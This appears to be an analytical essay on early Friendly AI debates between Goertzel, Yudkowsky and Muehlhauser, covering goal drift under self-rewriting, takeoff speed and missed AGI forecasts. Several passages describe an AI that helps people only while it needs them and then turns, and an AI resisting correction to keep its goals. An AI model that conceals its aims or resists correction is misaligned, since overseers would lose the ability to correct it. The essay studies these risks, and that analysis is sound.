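Novamente had a goal named MaximizeFriendliness. In *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) told the SL4 mailing list that programmers could make Novamente imitate Yudkowsky's design by keeping this goal always active and encouraging the system to treat its other goals as subgoals. Yudkowsky argued that such an AI would choose changes that kept it Friendly. Goertzel was less sure, because he thought the AI would sooner or later make a small mistake and become slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It would then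 use this poorer judgement to choose its next change.

If each rewriting preserves 99 per cent of the AI's accuracy about Friendliness, only 37 per cent remains after a hundred rewritings. But if each rewriting adds one point of error and the AI also finds and removes a fifth of the error it already has, the total never exceeds five points. The best reply to Goertzel is that an AI that wants to be Friendly has a reason to look for such errors. To find them, it must compare its idea of Friendliness with something that has not also drifted.

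Goertzel considered giving the AI a further goal of never changing its concept of Friendliness. He doubted this would work, because a concept gets its meaning from its relations to all other concepts. For instance, an AI might keep the rule that it must not harm people while its idea of harm gradually changed. He suggested instead that the AI stay in constant contact with Friendly humans, since people who regularly talk to one another tend to keep the same concepts. He did not claim this was certain to work. This approach also requires a slow takeoff, because humans can do very little to correct an AI that revises itself many times between conversations.

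In an essay on AI morality that May, Goertzel (2002) objected to the structure of Yudkowsky's goal system. He believed that complex minds tend to organise themselves with abstract ideas above concrete ones, and that kindness to human beings is too concrete to stay at the top. An AI might come to value life in general, with human life as one case among many, much as people value cows. His intuition was that such a reorganisation was very likely, and he thought Yudkowsky considered it fairly unlikely, but he added that no existing science could estimate the probability.

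By 2004 his candidate for the top of the hierarchy was a principle he named Voluntary Joyous Growth. The AI would try to increase happiness, choice, and the amount and complexity of pattern in the universe. He expected such an abstract principle to survive repeated rewriting better than a rule such as "Don't kill humans".

Even if Goertzel was right, the principle offers people less protection. An AI that weighs human choices against happiness and growth can override those choices, and he doubted that anyone could guarantee that people could keep living as they do now. He wrote that leaving the universe a legacy of voluntary joyous growth mattered more than whether the human race continued for millions of years. Many people would not consider an outcome safe if humanity did not survive, even if the AI's goals stayed stable.

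### Warning and time

Goertzel believed only experiments could settle these questions. In a message Yudkowsky quoted in May 2002, Goertzel wrote that it is very hard to predict from first principles whether a complex system will be stable. He compared the arguments on both sides to the rough arguments about the weather's stability that people found convincing before they learned about chaos. In 2004 he wrote that researchers would not be able to study how goals change under repeated self-modification until they had fairly intelligent self-modifying systems.

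Goertzel then proposed a plan:

1. Researchers would study AI below human level as quickly, intensively and carefully as possible.
2. They would present the results to the public, so that many people could judge them.
3. If self-modifying AI looked too dangerous, they would build an AI with stable goals and only slightly more than human intelligence. It would watch over humanity and prevent anyone from developing dangerous technology, while research continued very slowly.
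4. If the danger looked acceptable compared with others, they would build self-modifying AI as fast as possible and teach it their values.

He wanted the first step to go quickly because he feared that people would otherwise get molecular nanotechnology and radical genetic engineering before they had AI to help control those technologies. Researchers could test his hypothesis about abstract goals by giving some simple self-modifying AIs a concrete rule and others an abstract principle, and seeing which lasted longer.

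This plan works only if the faults that would make a powerful AI dangerous already show in a weaker one, and people have time to correct them before the AI becomes much more capable. Yudkowsky did not think developers could count on either condition. He thought the takeoff might begin while they still believed they were experimenting with a primitive system, and that they would not be able to try again.

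Some faults may also stay hidden while an AI is weak. An AI that helps people because it values them behaves much like one that helps them because it needs their electricity. The difference may become visible only when the second AI no longer needs people, and by then they can no longer correct it. Goertzel partly conceded this, writing that even these experiments would have limited value because a transcension makes all earlier expectations obsolete.

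His best reply is that working in advance does not avoid the problem. Yudkowsky's programmers might wrongly believe that the structure of Friendliness was complete, and they could hardly discover the mistake without running it in a system intelligent enough to test it. So Yudkowsky's approach needs experiments too. The two men disagreed about how capable the AI in those experiments could safely be, which depends on how suddenly its abilities might grow.

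### Goertzel and Muehlhauser

The argument resumed in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) and a sequel, between Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, by then executive director of the Singularity Institute. Goertzel objected to what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that an advanced AI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity. The blog post *Goertzel on Friendly AI* quotes his list of the reasons people gave for this idea: a mind picked at random would probably not be friendly; even roughly human values would be likely to change rapidly into something with little respect for people; and a hard takeoff was fairly likely once an AI reached a certain level, with little hope of stopping it.

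Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with Friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, raise it carefully, and make it part of society. This answers the first reason but not the other two, which concern what happens after the AI is raised. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him.

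In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser argued that an intelligent system makes plans to achieve its goals, so a superhuman one would find ways around any fixed rules that hindered it. It would also try to keep its goals from changing, because it is less likely to achieve a goal it no longer has. He thought such an AI would almost certainly pursue something other than what people want, because human wants are complicated and people do not fully understand them. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes the same difficulty in discussing the proposal to give an AI human goals before it improves itself beyond human control.

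If Muehlhauser was right, an AI's values would not drift as Goertzel feared, but its teachers would have to get them right before it could resist correction. A reader commenting on the first dialogue made the same point, that the AI's goals might be changeable at first but would become fixed once it understood its own design. Redefining happiness by hand would be useful only until then.

Goertzel replied that intelligence and goals depend on each other in practice. He thought it very unlikely that a superintelligence would want to turn every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse or only calculate the digits of pi. If he was right, an AI might abandon some bad goals as it became more intelligent. But one reader pointed out that some people happily spend their lives on pi. A reasonable-sounding goal, such as increasing the amount of pattern in the universe, can also be dangerous, since it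 may leave little room for people.

They also disagreed about whether developers could postpone self-improvement. Goertzel thought people could probably build an AI well above human intelligence without designing it for radical self-modification. Muehlhauser expected any advanced AI to want to improve itself, because greater ability would help it reach its goals. If he was right, developers could not postpone self-improvement just by leaving self-modification out of the design.

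Goertzel ended by admitting that he, too, lacked proof. He had a strong intuition that OpenCog, the system he was then developing, would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could argue only that this was plausible. He observed that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping somebody else's takes a much stronger argument. He was probably right about how society works, but a plausible hope of success is a weak reason to go ahead with a project whose failure could harm everyone.

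## The dates given, and what became of the projects

By the time Goertzel debated Muehlhauser in 2012, most of the dates he and Yudkowsky had given for a self-improving AI had passed. The table lists their forecasts in order. The Singularity Institute's estimate comes from *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, a blog post that criticises Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster.

| Made in | Forecaster | Event | Expected date |
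|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | A seed AI goes far beyond human intelligence | 2020 |
| January 2000 | Yudkowsky, in *The Plan to Singularity* | The Singularity | 2010 as a target, preferably 2005 |
| January 2001 | Yudkowsky | The Singularity | 2008, or as late as 2020 |
| 2001 | Singularity Institute | Its final-stage AI passes human intelligence | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 |
| April 2001 | Goertzel | First complete version of the AI Engine | Late 2002 or early 2003, if funded |
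| April 2001 | Goertzel | The AI Engine rewrites its own source code | About 2005 |
| April 2001 | Goertzel | A version far more intelligent than people | A few years after that |
| January 2002 | Yudkowsky | The Singularity | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 |

None of this had happened by the end of 2020, the latest year in the table. Neither man's project had produced a general intelligence.

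In 2001, Yudkowsky's best guess was that AI was seven to nine years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, found that experts and non-experts alike most often expect it in 15 to 25 years. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, collected individual forecasts and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups of people, one of which was a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s. People who often argue about the future with one another are likely to end up with similar dates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

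### How Yudkowsky arrived at 2008

In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a member of the Extropians list, recalled that Yudkowsky had first predicted the Singularity for 2035, then for 2025, and was now predicting it for 2008. Yudkowsky replied that his range still went up to 2020. But he called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity" and told Fehlinger he could rely on the Singularity coming by then. This was a worse mistake than the guess of 2008, because he had presented 2025 as practically certain.

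He gave the earlier date mainly because he now believed he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had previously imagined the whole human race pooling its computers and expertise to build one.

His estimate of the computing power it would need had also fallen by three or four orders of magnitude. He reasoned that the brain needs so many neurons mainly because they are slow. A spreadsheet would need massively parallel hardware too, he wrote, if it ran on a 200-hertz processor. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a cut of that size brings the date forward by 15 to 20 years, so the revision alone could have moved a hardware-based date from 2025 to between 2005 and 2010.

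Language models later needed far more computing power than a small cluster could supply in 2001. It may still have been possible to write a mind that needed less, but Yudkowsky had no working program to support his lower figure.

Another reason was that nanotechnology had advanced much faster than Yudkowsky expected. In 1999 he had guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he thought people would almost certainly misuse it. He therefore treated the 2010 target in *The Plan to Singularity* as a deadline. He wrote that it was probably the latest the Singularity could happen and still come before more destructive technologies, not the most likely date for it. The nanotechnology he feared did not arrive by 2010 either.

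Finally, he had changed the question. He used to ask how absurd it was to think that he would ever draw a state pension. Now he asked when he would have to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. To answer that, he had to plan for the early end of the range of dates he thought plausible, so this part of the shift from 2025 to 2008 needed no new evidence about AI.

Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess was 2008 to 2015, and that he widened it to 2005 to 2020 so that the Singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside the range. A defender suggested reading the range as a 70 per cent interval, which would mean that three in ten such forecasts should miss. That is a fair defence of the range, but not of what he told Fehlinger about 2025.

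### A ten-year schedule

*The Plan to Singularity* contains the only schedule that either man broke down into early stages with durations. Yudkowsky counted from the day he handed the design of Flare, his planned programming language, to other programmers:

- A simplified version, Flare Zero, would become public after six months to a year, and be good enough for AI work after one to two years.
- Aicore, the open-source AI framework, would do something impressive after two to three years.
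- Volunteers would need about another year to make Aicore ready for businesses, so it would not have many users before four years had passed.
- Everything else would take six years.

He called these times "wild guesses" and thought it pointless to schedule anything beyond the first versions. The last six years were just the time left before the deadline, yet they had to cover the self-optimizing compiler, the industry built around it and the seed AI. He said the seed AI would be the deepest research project humanity had ever faced.

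Yudkowsky gave no dates for the growth of the Singularity Institute because each stage would begin when somebody paid for it, and he thought this usually happened by chance. Legal work to set up a bare organisation would cost between $1,000 and $12,000. After that he hoped for one or two full-time developers, and then a couple of dozen staff. He wrote that a group of that size could probably reach the Singularity given unlimited time, so in his view more money would mainly have sped up the work.

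Nobody tested the schedule, because Yudkowsky dropped the plan for an AI industry within seven months. He kept it as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he expected, but the institute did not return to it. The plan lacked funding, and the widely used Aicore on which the other steps depended never existed.

Flare lasted a little longer. He had wanted to start with it because it was the most conventional part, which any competent and creative programmer could take over, and because the institute needed an early success. According to the project's 2001 documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language realistically could. It never attracted the community of programmers that the plan required, and nobody wrote a seed AI in it.

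Flare's failure is weak evidence on whether a seed AI is possible, because a new language can fail simply for lack of users. But it is a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's judgment of how long such work would take, since Flare needed no theory of intelligence and he had considered it the easy part.

### From building an AI to studying its safety

In 2005, the institute still hoped to build a seed AI. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Yudkowsky was then looking for a very small number of brilliant programmers. He said he had a deeper theory than the one in his 2002 paper, and that it might allow the project to succeed with fewer people. He warned that some people who had understood the earlier paper on the first try still lacked the ability to work on the project.

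Five years later, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) described a different purpose for the institute, which was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion through research, education and conferences. The institute was still operating, so a lack of money cannot be the whole reason it stopped trying to build an AI. It had no seed AI close to completion in 2010, the year its estimate had named as a likely date.

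Yudkowsky has since disowned his work from 2001 or earlier, which includes *The Plan to Singularity*, *Creating Friendly AI* and the three-stage plan of August 2001. On his personal website, he tells visitors to regard it as the work of a different person who happens to have the same name, and says he does not share that person's opinions.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticizes Yudkowsky's essays about his early mistakes as incomplete. The essays mainly fault his plans for ignoring how difficult and important it would be to make an AI safe. The post says that, to its author's knowledge, he had not publicly taken into account his failed dates or his overconfidence in his own designs. Admitting that a plan neglected safety does not address whether it was technically workable. The post acknowledges choosing bad predictions on purpose, so it does not show how often Yudkowsky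 was right.

In a later imaginary dialogue, Yudkowsky made fun of his 1999 forecast, which named the single year 2020 and gave no probabilities. He excused the omission by saying that almost nobody put probability distributions on such forecasts at the time. But Hanson, who argued with him on the same mailing list, had been writing about betting on scientific theories since 1990. Yudkowsky has also said that he avoids naming years because he fears that any probabilities he stated would be less sensible than his intuitions. Avoiding years means he can't miss another date, but it also makes his expectations harder to check.

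Eliezer Yudkowsky's aims have changed more than his view of what AI could do. In 2000 he hoped to create a superhuman AI as soon as possible, so that it could protect people from nanotechnology. By 2022 he was saying that an AI with the wrong goals would almost certainly kill everyone, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog

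Goertzel and a group of friends founded Webmind Inc., which closed three and a half years later. He blamed the slump in technology shares. He forecast that the AI Engine would be complete in 18 to 24 months, assuming the remaining team found new funding. By February 2002, ten months after the forecast, they were writing Novamente instead. It is therefore unknown whether two years and enough money would have produced the program he described, one that "knows who and what it is", converses intelligently and learns from experience.

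Slow hardware was probably an obstacle as well as a lack of money, since Goertzel described the hardware of 2001 as barely adequate for a complete AI. A funded team might have finished the program on time and then found that it ran too slowly to learn much from its teachers.

The later projects are better evidence about the design, because they lasted much longer. Novamente led to OpenCog, which became an open-source project in 2008 and was still being developed by Goertzel when he debated Muehlhauser. He had expected the AI Engine to take about four years to start rewriting its own source code. None of its successors had gone through the four steps of his pathway after more than a decade of work.

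Goertzel could still reply that none of the projects had the resources it needed. In 2001 he quoted Voss's explanation of why so few people were building general AI. Voss estimated that 80 per cent of AI researchers did not want to work on general intelligence, that journals and funders pushed 80 per cent of the rest into other work, and that 80 per cent of those who remained had the wrong ideas. This leaves eight researchers in every thousand, and Voss thought nearly all of them lacked the means to carry out their ideas.

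The trouble with this explanation is that a researcher with the wrong ideas and no money can easily believe he is one of the eight. To find out whether he is, someone would have to fund his design generously and see whether it still failed.

Investors did eventually put enormous sums into general AI, but mostly through language models. When Goertzel listed his competitors in 2001, he included Artificial Intelligence Enterprises, a small Israeli company that was using statistical learning to make a program understand and produce language. He contrasted this with his own team's attention to meaning and "deep cognition". Language models are distantly related to the company's approach, since they are also statistical, though on a far larger scale. Their success shows that his kind of hand-designed architecture was not the only way to get a program that people can converse with. It remains unknown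 how far his own design would have got with the same resources.

### An AI that could work in an AI laboratory

By 2011 Goertzel was separating the dates from the claim about self-improvement. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore 2011), he and Loosemore argued that the one absolute prerequisite for an explosion is an AI intelligent enough to understand its own design. They timed the explosion from the point when a sufficiently well-qualified AI "turns up for work" at an AI research laboratory. They treated everything before that, including the AI's construction and training, as a separate debate, and offered no date of their own for it.

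This keeps the order of the 2001 pathway but is more explicit about what the last step requires. An AI that could do all the chores in a house might count as generally intelligent, yet be unable to do research on minds. If so, people would still do the thinking that progress depended on, and growth would continue at its usual pace. Like Hall, they thought an AI that matched an average person might not be enough for the last step.

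Loosemore and Goertzel also replaced Goertzel's guess of a few years with a wider range. They wrote that the first such AI might take five years to double its intelligence if it needed an expensive supercomputer whose owners moved slowly, or two months if it ran open-source software on ordinary computers and needed little besides more hardware. They were interested in a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level. If the rate stayed constant, a thousandfold rise would take about 50 years at the slower speed and 20 months at the faster one.

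They were willing to call even a century-long rise in intelligence an explosion, because AIs would still be creating AIs more intelligent than themselves. This makes their conclusion easier to defend than the forecast of 2001, partly because it predicts less. A person deciding how urgently to prepare would want to know whether the rise will take 20 months or 100 years.

The essay also conflicts with Yudkowsky's old hope of building a seed AI on his own cluster. Loosemore and Goertzel thought it unlikely that a lone inventor could outpace teams working on similar projects, or that a team could keep such long, difficult work secret. In 2008, Yudkowsky still imagined a small group making a discovery and building the AI in a basement.

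Goertzel also thought that an AI at the level of a toddler would not become dangerous by modifying itself. This follows from the prerequisite, since a toddler could not work in a laboratory. One reader objected that the comparison is misleading, because an AI might know as little about the world as a toddler and already work with code better than any adult. Another pointed out that some toddlers grow up to found AI companies, and a third replied that growing up and learning are different from redesigning one's own brain. The first objection is the strongest, because language models learned to program so early that a child's age is a poor guide to when an AI could start to improve its own software.

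### What a missed date can show

Suppose a forecaster expects it to take two years to build a teachable AI, two more to teach it software engineering, and another four for it to go far beyond human intelligence, eight years in all. If the first step takes 25 years and the others go as predicted, the total is 31 years. The forecast is off by 23 years, even though the forecaster was right about the order of the steps and the speed of the last one.

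The 2001 forecasts failed at about this point. Neither team completed a general intelligence, so neither reached the stage whose speed Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about. The missed dates also don't show whether self-modification should begin before or after teaching, because Goertzel's projects stopped before the last step and Yudkowsky's never produced a complete seed AI.

These outcomes affect how much we should trust Goertzel's and Yudkowsky's other estimates. Goertzel had a team, several years of experience and most of the code for his first step, and he still greatly underestimated how long it would take. His guess about the last step had no such experience behind it, and neither did Yudkowsky's estimates. It is reasonable to allow for a larger error in both directions, because a person who is too optimistic about building an AI is not necessarily too optimistic about how quickly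 it will improve.

Why a date was missed can matter more than by how much. If the first general AI comes late only because few people paid for the work, we learn almost nothing from the delay about what the AI will do next. But if it comes late because it needs enormous computing power, the rise that follows may be slower too. Yudkowsky expected an AI on a small cluster to have the rest of the world's computers to expand into. An AI that already fills one of the largest data centres has much less room to expand. Loosemore and Goertzel similarly wrote that, with a massive effort, people might build hundreds of copies of a world-class supercomputer in a couple of years, but probably not a million.
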